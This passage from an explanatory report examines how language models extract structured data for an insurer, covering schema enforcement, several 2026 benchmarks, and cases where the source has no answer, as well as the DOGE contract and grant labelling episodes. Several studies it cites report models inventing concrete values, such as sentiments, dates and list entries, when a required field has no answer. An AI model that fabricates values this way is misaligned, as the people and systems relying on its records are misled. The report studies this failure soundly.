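In the main experiment, the schema appeared only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on the 115 meeting records with three models, this time also asking each model's provider to enforce the schema. Value accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and fell by 0.7 for GPT-5.4.

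Even these small changes mostly reflect how many records were valid. The benchmark scores every value in an invalid record as zero, and enforcement raised the share of valid records by almost ten percentage points for both Gemini models. Accuracy among valid records alone (value accuracy divided by the share of valid records) hardly changed, going from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 24.6% to 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and from 20.7% to 21.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 returned fewer valid records with enforcement than without it (81% against 87%), possibly because the limit of 2,048 output tokens cut some records off.

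Function calls show a similar pattern. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised validity by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5 points. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of errors that no mask on the format could prevent. In one, the model picked the wrong value from the permitted list.

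The test closest to the insurer's task is *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), which ran 22 open-weight models and GPT-4o on 995 emails, such as IT support requests and sick notes. GPT-4o had written the emails from completed records, and the researchers then checked them, so every email contained all the answers. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B tied for first place, with scores of 0.96 for fields and 0.52 for whole records.

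The messages contain 6.4 values on average, so if errors were independent, 96% accuracy would leave about 77% of records fully correct, far more than 52%. The generous field score probably explains much of the difference. A quarter of the score depends on field names, which good models almost always get right, and a text value gets full credit if it is within about 10% of the correct spelling. A slightly misspelt surname can therefore get full credit as a value but still make the record incorrect.

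Tenckhoff and colleagues also compared a prompt containing the schema and an example with the same prompt plus enforcement. These are the totals for all models:

| Outcome | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| No usable record | 1,597 | 18 |

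Enforcement nearly eliminated unusable replies, but the number of wrong values rose by almost half. Some of the increase comes from replies that used to fail completely and now contain values that can be graded. That can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek-R1 14B's fully correct records fell from 433 to 364. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem implies that the mask alone should not lower accuracy, so something else probably changed. For example, DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons before it answers, and enforcement may have prevented that.

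Enforcement sometimes makes extraction worse, but in *Lot Machine* (2026), a test on auction catalogues, it improved extraction slightly for most models. Overall, the insurer should expect enforcement to make little difference to how often its valid records are correct.

### Two benchmarks called ExtractBench

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 share the name ExtractBench. Their headline results, 4.6% and 95.6%, differ mainly because the benchmarks count different things.

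The low figure comes from *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a February study by the company Contextual AI. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 PDF documents with five schemas, and 4.6% of the fields passed. Every field in an invalid record counted as a failure, and only 107 of the 210 attempts produced a valid record. No model produced a valid record for company financial filings, which have a 369-field schema and account for 84% of all the fields in the test. Without these filings, the pass rate is 28%. Among valid records alone it is 72.9%, although those tend to come from the easier documents. The 4.6% therefore mostly measures validity, and quoting it as the accuracy of frontier models would be misleading.

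The providers' own enforcement lowered validity from 51% to 37%, largely because the providers rejected some schemas. All of them rejected the schema for résumés, which had produced valid records in 26 of 42 attempts with a prompt alone. The effect on values was mixed. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%, while GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6% to 51%.

The high figure comes from LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, July 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Its main score, F1, combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of expected values that the system found. LlamaIndex's best product came first with 95.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% as a coding agent, which can write and run programs to search the document, and 88.7% when limited to a single call.

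Some models scored much lower on long documents. In a single call, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. On the long documents, about 84% of the values it returned were correct, but it found only about 27% of those it should have returned, mostly because it left out whole rows. Schema validation rarely detects this, since a list with 900 entries is usually as valid as one with 3,000. The GPT-5.5 agent's score also dropped, from 95.7% to 78.9%. The Claude Opus 4.8 agent scored 88.1% on long documents, close to its score on short ones, but it failed to produce a result for 34 of the 370 documents, mostly because of size limits.

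The ranking warrants some caution for two reasons. LlamaIndex sells the top-ranked system, and the answer key for many of the real documents came from agreement between several extraction systems, with a reviewer settling the disagreements. If all the systems made the same error, it would have entered the key as the correct answer.

F1 does not show how many documents were extracted without error. *ExtractBench Pro* (November 2026) also reports a perfect extraction rate for ten coding agents and eight configurations of commercial extraction services, and found its documents difficult for all of them.

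A one-page letter with four fields is easy by the standards of all these tests. If the insurer's model matched the GPT-5.5 agent's 95.7% on short documents in every field, and its errors were independent, about 84% of its records would be fully correct. That may be good enough for sorting the post, but probably not for paying claims automatically.

### Letting software copy

Giving the model fewer fields to fill can make more records fully correct. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarizes a work shift's log for the next crew. In the first version, the model had to produce the entire summary from a single prompt. Every reply was valid JSON, but each had at least one required section missing or empty.

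The engineers then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the log. For more than half of the fields it did. They rebuilt the system in four steps:

1. Software copies the existing values, such as timestamps, entry numbers, severity levels and the operator's own descriptions.
2. The model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need interpretation, such as the type of event. It attaches the entry number to each answer.
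3. Software uses the entry numbers to join the model's answers to the copied values. If the model has also supplied a value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.
4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to the entries that support it.

On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries with all their required sections rose from zero to 47%. It reached 73% and then 100% after the engineers made the software state explicitly when there was nothing to report. The copied fields matched the log every time.

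The 100% measures only whether the sections are present, so a summary that misclassified every event could still pass. Microsoft gives no accuracy figure for the model's classifications and calls the fourth step the least validated. Copying fields with software can still raise the share of fully correct records. If the model gets each field it fills right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, having software copy 12 of 20 fields raises that share from 82% to 92%.

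Even a model that can handle much harder work can make errors when it copies data, so there is reason to have software do the copying. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang) tested a commercial travel agent that searches for flights with ordinary software and then has a language model present the results. The model received the correct list of flights and only had to write it out, but it corrupted 11–13% of the table cells, with errors such as wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. The rate was about the same for a plain table, JSON, and JSON with an enforced schema. When software sent the list directly to the customer's screen, every cell was correct, and the reply took about a quarter as long as it did with the plain table.

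That test required no judgement. A follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), added requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version of the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash had all the flights in its prompt and wrote out a new table for each request. In the other, the model only translated the request into filter settings, and software applied them to the stored flights. The first version gave a fully correct table in 45.7% of 339 replies and the second in 92.3%.

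The size of the table explains much of the difference. When the model wrote the table itself, its success rate fell from 83% with five flights to 6% with 100, while the filter version made no mistakes in 93 runs. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled longer tables but still failed half the time at 198 flights. In 96 of the 99 failures that Hoang examined by hand, the flights in the table were real but the selection was wrong. In one case the model wrote out 55 of 74 flights, then filtered only those 55 at the next request.

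Hoang works for the company that runs the agent. The models were not the strongest available in 2026, so a newer one might copy longer tables reliably. The answer key also came from the same filter code that the second version uses, so a bug in that code would have counted only against the first. The second version's remaining errors are still useful to the insurer. Of its 26 wrong replies, 22 came from wrong filter settings, which the software applied exactly, so the customer saw accurate details of the wrong flights.

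### What copying can prove

An engineer can prove by reading the code that a copied field is identical to its source, just as they can prove that a record fits its schema, and this stays true if the insurer changes the model. But the source may be wrong. If an operator logged the wrong severity, Microsoft's summary repeats the mistake.

Copied values can also end up in the wrong place. In Microsoft's published code, an entry appears in a section only if the model listed its number there. The software could catch omissions by checking that the model assigned every number to a section, but it could not tell whether the model chose the right section, because it relies on the model to decide that.

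The insurer has less to copy than Microsoft did, because a letter has no labelled fields. If it adds the date of receipt to its record, it could divide the work like this:

| Field | How the pipeline fills it | What is certain without testing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Date received | Software copies it from the mail system | It equals the date in the mail system |
| Amount | Software finds every sum in the letter and the model picks one | The sum appears in the letter |
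| Date of loss | The model interprets the claimant's words | It is a calendar date no later than the date received |
| Claim type | The model chooses a label | The label is on the list |
| Next action | A fixed rule works it out from the other fields | It follows from those fields, even if they are wrong |

Only the first row is certain to be a faithful copy of the right value. The others reduce the number of possible mistakes, but the insurer still has to measure how often the model makes them. If software finds the sums, the model also doesn't have to give their exact position, which remains hard. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best system scored 84.9% for returning a correct value with the right page, but only 46.4% for returning a correct value with the right place on the page.

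In the letter about the burst pipe, the software would find only one sum, the plumber's $480, so the model would have nothing else to pick. The record would give $480 as the amount of the claim, which would be copied correctly but wrong, because the claimant is still waiting for the price of a new kitchen floor.

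## Invented values when a required field has no answer in the source

The insurer's third condition was that a field stays blank when the letter does not contain the answer. The letter about the burst pipe gives no total, and the pipe could have burst on either 7 or 8 March. Any single sum or date in those fields is a fabrication, meaning a concrete value that the source does not establish, even if it later turns out to be right. Reading the letter more carefully cannot prevent this error. The correct output is a blank, so the schema has to allow one and the model has to use it.

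### How a required field removes the blank

When a letter gives no exact date, a model writing free text can say so. If the schema has a required date field, constrained decoding blocks that statement, and the model can't complete the record without entering a date, even though the letter doesn't give one.

Suppose another claimant writes only that the kitchen is damaged. For the claim type, the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.96, "water" 0.03 and "fire" 0.01. The insurer's list has no "unknown", so the mask removes it and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.04. "Water" now has a probability of 0.75, and the finished record looks just like one for a burst pipe. The list's "other" label would also be false, because it means the cause is known but not listed.

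A free-text field is safer because it accepts almost any characters, so the model can write "not stated in the letter" and still produce a valid record. An enum without an escape value can't hold such a disclaimer, and neither can a number, a true-or-false field or a properly typed date. Unfortunately, values in these fields are also the easiest to check against an answer key.

Developers can easily write a schema that doesn't let the model leave a field blank. OpenAI's Structured Outputs requires every field, so a developer who wants an optional one has to add null to its permitted types. OpenAI warns in its guide that the model always tries to fit the schema, which can lead to invented content when the input is unrelated to it. In a forum thread, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer describes giving GPT-5.2 an empty input and getting back a filled-in invoice. This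 is only an anecdote, since the developer saw it in OpenAI's testing interface and could not reproduce it through the API.

### The PhantomFill experiment

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026), an independent researcher, measured how often models fabricate when the answer is certain to be missing. Usman generated 40 social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The models had to describe how people reacted. A second set contains 20 customer support tickets for phone calls with no transcript.

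Thirteen models received the same posts and the same question in three formats:

- free text of two to four sentences
- a JSON schema with an escape value in every field ("insufficient_evidence" for enums, null for strings and lists)
- a JSON schema with required fields and no escape values, including a sentiment label, a list with a minimum length and a representative quote

In the two JSON formats, a program counted any concrete value in an unanswerable field as a fabrication. Another language model judged the free-text answers, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. The table shows the share of trials with a fabrication, starting with the models that fabricated least in free text. Each cell has 40 trials, except the two JSON cells for Opus, which have 53.

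| Model | Free text | Schema with escape values | Schema without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
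| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest result. In free text, it almost always answered that there was no reply data, and when the schema offered escape values, it always used them. When the schema had no escape values, it described the mood of people whose replies it had never seen, and did so in all 40 trials. With the support tickets, it fabricated answers in all 20 trials without escape values, but in none of the trials with free text or escape values.

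The tickets also show the difference between field types. Under the schema without escape values, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment, an enum, in all 20 trials. For example, it reported a customer as "frustrated" when the ticket showed only a high priority and three earlier contacts. It never invented a value for the customer quote, a free string, and instead wrote "no quote available". It invented entries in the list of complaints in 3 trials.

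Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination fits GPT-5.5 but is too strong for most of the other models. All nine open-weight models fabricated in at least 65% of their free-text answers, and Sonnet did so in 98%, so the schema had little room to make them worse. An insurer using one of these models would often get fabricated answers with or without a schema.

Telling models not to guess helped much less when they had to fill required fields. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction against inferring sentiment cut fabrication in free text from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, though it reduced Phi-4's rate from 100% to zero. This part of the experiment had only ten trials per model.

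The three Claude models differ from one another as much as they do from other companies' models. Haiku, the smallest, refused to fill in the schema without escape values in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Sonnet filled it with invented values in 90% of trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. Usman infers that this behaviour comes from training rather than size, which is plausible, but the experiment cannot identify what in the training made the difference. The behaviour also depends on the task, because Sonnet refused to fill in the support ticket form in all 20 trials. When Usman included the call transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were not due to general caution.

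PhantomFill is a small, single-author study of two artificial tasks in English, with items generated from templates, so its exact percentages could easily differ on real insurance letters. Usman also ran the four commercial models through their makers' coding tools, which add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these instructions would make the models more honest, but instructions written for a coding tool could equally push a model to complete whatever format the user requests.

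### Escape values under constrained decoding

In earlier tests, Usman had only asked for JSON, so a model could still ignore the schema. Usman then used constrained decoding to enforce the schema on five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models fabricated values in 98–100% of trials when the schema had no escape values, and in every trial when it did.

In about 200 trials, none of the five models used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, the three fields that determine whether the output counts as a fabrication. Two of them used it 12 times in total for a less important field, the level of controversy. Typically, one of these 12 records had a "positive" sentiment, three themes and an invented quote, followed by "insufficient_evidence" for controversy. The models could produce the value, so a technical fault does not explain why they left it out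 of the other fields.

A mask can also make a model decline less often even when declining is a permitted answer. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) had small Qwen3 models pick one of ten software tools for a request or answer "None". When no tool fitted, the 0.6-billion-parameter model correctly declined 65% of English requests when it answered in free text, but 35.5% when the mask allowed just the ten names and "None". The 4-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 57% to 48%. When a tool did fit, all the models chose it more often with the mask.

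Nguyen and colleagues' theorem that masking never lowers the chance of a correct answer covers only answers already in the permitted form, so it doesn't contradict this finding. The model would probably have worded the lost refusals differently, for instance as a sentence explaining that nothing on the list was suitable. The mask blocks the beginning of that sentence, and the most likely remaining token may belong to a tool's name.

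Lee also measured how much probability the mask removed from the first token. In an exploratory analysis, this share strongly predicted the loss of accuracy when it was above about 48%, but had no bearing on it below that. In the damaged kitchen example, the mask removed 96%. An insurer that runs its own model could log this figure and send records with a high share to a person, but someone would first have to test whether this works for insurance letters.

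*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence for escape values. It used 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements. Eight open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters had to list items, such as the requests in an email, under a schema that set a minimum number of entries. When the decoder enforced the minimum and the document held fewer items, 90.1% of the lists contained too many. Allowing "N/A" and telling the model in the prompt to use it for missing information reduced this to 51.0%.

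The test closest to a single required field used documents with no item to find and a minimum of one entry. Enforcing the minimum produced at least one false entry in 82.4% of outputs, compared with 34.9% when the schema had no minimum and 30.0% when "N/A" was available. The explicit instruction, the larger models and the real documents may all have contributed to a better result than PhantomFill's. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, rarely used "N/A" when the minimum was three or five.

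### False values, broken records and blanks

When a field has no answer, the insurer can receive a false value, a record that breaks the schema, or a blank. Usman uses the term "refusal tax" for the harm a broken record causes, since a program that expects JSON will treat a prose explanation as a failure. In the main experiment, only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced neither fabrications nor broken records.

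A broken record does the insurer far less harm than a false one. The validator catches it, an adjuster reads the letter, and the claim takes a little longer. A false date passes every check on the form and can affect whether the policy covers the damage. A blank is better than either, because the rest of the record remains usable and the adjuster can see which field needs attention. On the support tickets, Opus came close to this by returning a JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The object broke the schema, but a program could still read it.

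Under constrained decoding, a model can't break the format to avoid inventing a value. Haiku's 0% fabrication rate depended on being able to write prose instead of JSON, which a mask would block. Usman did not test the Claude models with an enforced schema, so it is unknown whether Haiku would stay at 0%. It might put a disclaimer in a string field, or it might fabricate values like the other models. Constrained decoding could therefore increase fabrication while guaranteeing the record's format, unless the schema lets the model leave the field blank.

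Automatic retries carry a similar risk. Many software libraries respond to an invalid record by sending the error message back to the model and asking again. Barali and Paudel did this whenever a model returned fewer entries than the minimum. Before the retry, 10.0% of these lists from Qwen3.5-9B and 14.0% of those from Kimi K3 had more entries than the document supported. Afterwards, the shares were 69.0% and 78.3%. The insurer should send such a record to an adjuster the first time it fails.

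### Placeholder values

Some developers cannot change the schema, because other software already depends on it. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, faced this problem in a benchmark from Apple that tests how well models extract data from images. Many of its schemas come from real software, and some have required fields that the image does not answer. The prompt therefore specifies a placeholder for each type of field:

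| Field type | Placeholder |
|---|---|
| String | # |
| Number | 0 |
| True or false | false |
| Date | 1970-01-01 |
| Enum | the first value on the list |

The schema's own default, if any, takes priority, and other limits in the schema can change the placeholder. The prompt also includes the rule "Never hallucinate values". These rules give every unanswerable field one predictable answer, so a program can mark the output.

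These placeholders would be a poor choice for the insurer. Software can recognise "#", and a claim dated 1 January 1970 would at least look odd, but a zero could be a real amount and "false" could be a real answer. The enum rule is the worst because it picks the first label, which on the insurer's list is "water". Every letter that gave no cause would become a water claim, and nothing in the record would distinguish it from a real one. PhantomFill's scoring would count that label as a fabrication. A placeholder is safe only if it can never be a real answer, which makes it an escape value.

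### Missing and conflicting evidence

If a schema has only one escape value, an adjuster can't tell why a field is blank. The letter may lack the date, or the claimant may write 7 March while the plumber's invoice says 9 March. The adjuster would ask for a date in the first case and compare the documents in the second.

Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *EviBench*, tested whether models can tell these situations apart. They took product information from Chinese shopping livestreams, including images, video, speech and text, and removed some of it or edited the text to contradict the rest. The 3,182 questions include 668 on which the model should abstain. Each output has seven fields, among them the value, the sources that support it, a true-or-false field for abstaining, and one of four evidence states:

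- *supported*: all the sources are present and they support an answer
- *missing*: some sources are absent, but the rest are enough
- *insufficient*: the remaining evidence does not support an answer
- *conflict*: the sources contradict each other on the point in question

GPT-5.5 abstained on 97.0% of the questions where it should have, but named the correct evidence state in only 38.5% of all cases. This may be less serious than it looks, because a model that labelled all 1,720 examples whose correct state was "missing" as "supported" would score at most 46% on evidence states, even if it abstained at exactly the right times. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained almost as reliably as GPT-5.5 and named the state correctly 76.6% of the time. Both models had written the first drafts of the questions and answers, which people then checked, and this may have helped them.

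Unnecessary blanks were more common than missed ones. GPT-5.5 abstained on 16.2% of the questions it could have answered. Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 1,000 letters give no date of loss. A model that always fills a required field would invent 100 dates. With an abstain field and GPT-5.5's rates from EviBench, the insurer would get about 3 invented dates and 97 correct blanks, plus 146 blanks for letters that do contain the date. It would avoid 97 false records, but adjusters would have to read 243 letters, more than half of them needlessly. The rates for insurance letters may be very different, so the insurer has to measure both kinds of error to weigh the false records avoided against the extra reading.

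A model faces a similar choice when it is asked to act. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tested software agents on pairs of requests, removing a value the agent needed from one request in each pair. Across 107 pairs, GPT-5.4 chose correctly between acting and holding back 81.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the weakest of the seven models.

### Four schemas for the date of loss

The table compares four ways the insurer can define the date field for the letter about the burst pipe.

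| Schema | Correct output for this letter | What software can check | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required date | None is possible | The date is not after 16 March | Which date it invents |
| Date or null | Null | Whether the field is blank | Using null when it should |
| Status, then date or null | "Ambiguous" and null | The status and the date are compatible | Choosing the right status |
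| Date with a quotation, or null | Null | The quotation is in the letter | Whether the quotation supports the date |

If the date field is required, the model has to pick 7 or 8 March, and an adjuster reading the record cannot tell that the letter left the day open. The obvious first improvement is to allow null, which adds only one type to the insurer's schema and would probably help a great deal with a model like GPT-5.5. But an adjuster who sees a null still cannot tell whether the letter gave no date, gave an ambiguous one, or gave one that the model overlooked.

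A status field can record the difference. The insurer could allow "stated", "ambiguous", "conflicting" and "not stated", and place this field before the date. OpenAI's models fill in fields in the order of the schema, so the model chooses the status before a written date can influence that choice. The schema can also offer two alternatives, one that pairs "stated" with a date and one that pairs any other status with null. The mask then blocks a record that contains both "not stated" and a date. OpenAI does not allow such alternatives at the top level of a schema, so the insurer has to put them inside a field. The mask cannot prevent the model from choosing "stated" and inventing a date.

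A quotation gives software something to compare with the letter. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting data on battery ageing, uses a rule that the insurer could adopt. If *v* is the value, *e* the quotation and ⊥ a blank, then every field must satisfy

$$v = \bot \quad \text{or} \quad (e \text{ occurs in the source and } e \text{ entails } v)$$

Searching the source text for the quotation catches some errors. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), 7.7% of the passages a model supplied as evidence had no match in the source at 80% similarity. Excluding passages that interpreted tables and figures lowered this to 1.4%.

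Checking that the quotation entails the value is harder. For the insurer's letter, the model could return 7 March with the quotation "the weekend before last". Those words are in the letter, but they fit 8 March equally well. The model could also quote the date printed at the top of the letter, which has nothing to do with the pipe. In Barali and Paudel's tests, most of the surplus entries were real text from the document, such as the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" in a list of requests. About half passed a check that they occurred in the source.

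Stricter rules catch more errors but also remove correct values. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) required each value from a set of test records to match its quotation in numbers and units. This check and additional rules for particular fields turned the remaining plausible errors into blanks. They also removed correct values whose quotations were abbreviated or incomplete, and the share of facts that the two models recovered fell to 91.5% and 89.3%. One wrong value of 65 g passed the general check because the quoted sentence stated 65 g, and only a rule for that field removed it.

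If the insurer required the day and month to appear in the quotation, software would rightly reject 7 March for this letter, but it would also reject a correct date for a pipe that burst "on Christmas Day". A different pair of fields, one for the earliest possible date and one for the latest, might suit this letter better than any of the four schemas. The model could then enter 7 and 8 March, which is all that can be learned from the letter. Both fields would still need to allow null for letters that don't mention a date at all.

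### What training contributes

The schema determines whether an honest record is possible, and the model's training strongly influences whether the model produces one. For GPT-5.5, adding escape values alone cut fabrication on the social media posts from 100% to zero. The same change made almost no difference to most of the open-weight models, which also invented answers in free text.

Models sometimes invent values even after noticing that the source doesn't supply enough. When Barali and Paudel let Qwen3.5-9B reason before answering, they searched its reasoning for typical phrases and found mentions of the shortage of items in 88–89% of the outputs with too many entries. Making the model reason first works well for recovering lost accuracy on mathematics problems, but it may therefore not help when the source has no answer.

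Training can change this behaviour. Shan and colleagues trained four open-weight models on examples with missing and conflicting evidence, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on pairs of inputs that share a question but differ in their evidence. Qwen3-Omni-30B's abstention rate on questions that required abstention rose from 22.6% to 89.1%, while its unnecessary refusals fell from 27.2% to 11.2%. TLive-Omni-4B's abstention rate rose from 47.3% to 98.8%, but its unnecessary refusals also rose, from 23.0% to 27.3%. Before the training, 97–99.9% of the four models' outputs already fitted the schema, so a format check would have missed the problem that the training addressed.

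An insurer that buys access to a commercial model usually has to accept the model's existing training, but it can choose between models by testing them on letters that lack an answer. Many extraction tests include no such cases. Every email in Tenckhoff and colleagues' benchmark contained all the answers, so a high score doesn't show whether a model leaves a field blank when the answer is missing. Ferguson and colleagues count invented and omitted values separately, because the first add false information and the second lose true information. Zhang and colleagues' LlamaIndex benchmark gives a model credit for correctly returning null when a field is unanswerable.

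The insurer would have to rerun this test for every new model version, because the fabrication rate can differ as much as it did between Haiku and Sonnet, two models from the same company.

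## Whether each label has a definition against which it can be wrong

The insurer's fourth condition was that each label has a definition, so that every test letter has a right answer. The source of that answer depends on the label.

Some labels can be checked against a record. If the model gives the wrong invoice number, anyone can find the error by looking at the invoice. Other labels follow an agreed rule. Hospitals, for example, code diagnoses using a published manual, and two coders who disagree can look up which of them misapplied it. Labels such as "abusive" or "wasteful" depend on judgement. Nobody can look up whether a comment is abusive, so the answer key for a test is just the opinion of the people who labelled the comments.

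The date the insurer received a claim is a matter of record. The claim type can follow a rule once the insurer writes one. If the insurer added a "suspicious" label to pick out possible fraud, applying it would be a judgement.

### How far people agree

Suppose two adjusters separately read the same 100 letters and mark the suspicious ones.

| | Adjuster B: suspicious | Adjuster B: not suspicious |
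|---|---|---|
| Adjuster A: suspicious | 4 | 6 |
| Adjuster A: not suspicious | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 letters, which sounds good. But each marks only 10% of the letters, so they would often agree even if they marked letters at random. Both would choose "suspicious" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and "not suspicious" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

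$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each adjuster had marked half the letters and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76. Kappa is much lower for the rare label because the adjusters mostly agree on the ordinary letters. They agreed on four of the 16 letters that at least one of them found suspicious.

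This disagreement limits what an accuracy figure can mean. A model that copied adjuster A perfectly would score 100% against A's answers but 88% against B's. No model can average more than 94% across the two sets of answers, because any answer on the 12 disputed letters matches only one adjuster. A useless model that never marked a letter as suspicious would score 90% against either adjuster, which is higher than the 88% the adjusters score against each other.

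How much people agree varies widely between labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no label from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models applied each label to 100 texts, using the same written instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but works for more than two annotators. Among the three people, alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric.

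All the models except the oldest agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. On the seven labels with more human agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 among the people and between 0.47 and 0.64 for these models. The models also had trouble with the texts that people disagreed on. On these labels, the models matched the third person about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, compared with 66% when they disagreed.

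Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a person. That seems right, but the model's label isn't necessarily correct either, since people and models can misread a text in the same way. The three annotators had no training or practice round, so an experienced team would probably agree more.

### The "munchable" contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote a program to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and finished a first version on his second day. The program used a language model to label each contract "munchable" or not, ProPublica reported that June.

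Lavingia's main instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. He also told the model to flag "soft services", anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and work that VA staff could do themselves. Some categories came with detailed examples, but ProPublica found no definition of DEI, of a "necessary consultant" or of "core medical/benefits". The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

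The model flagged several contracts for internet service, describing one as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". Yet the prompt's opening lines, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, exempt healthcare IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care. The prompt does not specify whether an office internet connection counts as direct support, so anyone marking the model's answers would have had to decide.

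The program also extracted each contract's value, and it put more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These errors were easy to prove because public databases hold the real figures, and Lavingia said VA staff later corrected them. The "munchable" labels could not be corrected in the same way because no database records which contracts are munchable. ProPublica also found that every clarification made to the prompt in response to past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag.

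The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and Lavingia gave VA employees the list with the contracts labelled "munchable" at the top. ProPublica found that the VA later cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. It is unclear how many cancellations the labels caused. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica later reported that Democratic members of a Senate committee had counted 655.

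Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He also said no contract ended without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said employees review each decision several times and called the vetting of contracts a "commonsense precedent".

### The humanities grants

DOGE used an even shorter prompt on grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. The details come from a federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). NEH staff had already rated grants made under President Biden by their connection to DEI and related topics. Justin Fox of DOGE then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants the staff had rated "N/A".

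Fox began his prompt with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for "Yes." or "No." and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, he submitted 1,162 grant descriptions. ChatGPT received only these short descriptions from a spreadsheet, not the applications. Fox testified that he had not defined DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

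ChatGPT labelled a study of ancient writings attributed to Moses as DEI, along with a history of how the plastics industry changed building codes. Fortune (2026) reported that it did the same for a museum's $349,000 request to replace its heating and air-conditioning system. At least the plastics and museum labels are wrong under any ordinary definition of DEI, so a label can be clearly wrong even when nobody has defined it.

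Other answers are harder to mark. ChatGPT also answered yes for a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California. Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, testified that the project was not DEI. But the wording "relate at all" is broad enough to include it, so whether ChatGPT made an error depends on a definition that Fox never wrote. Without that definition, one could list the absurd answers but not calculate an error rate.

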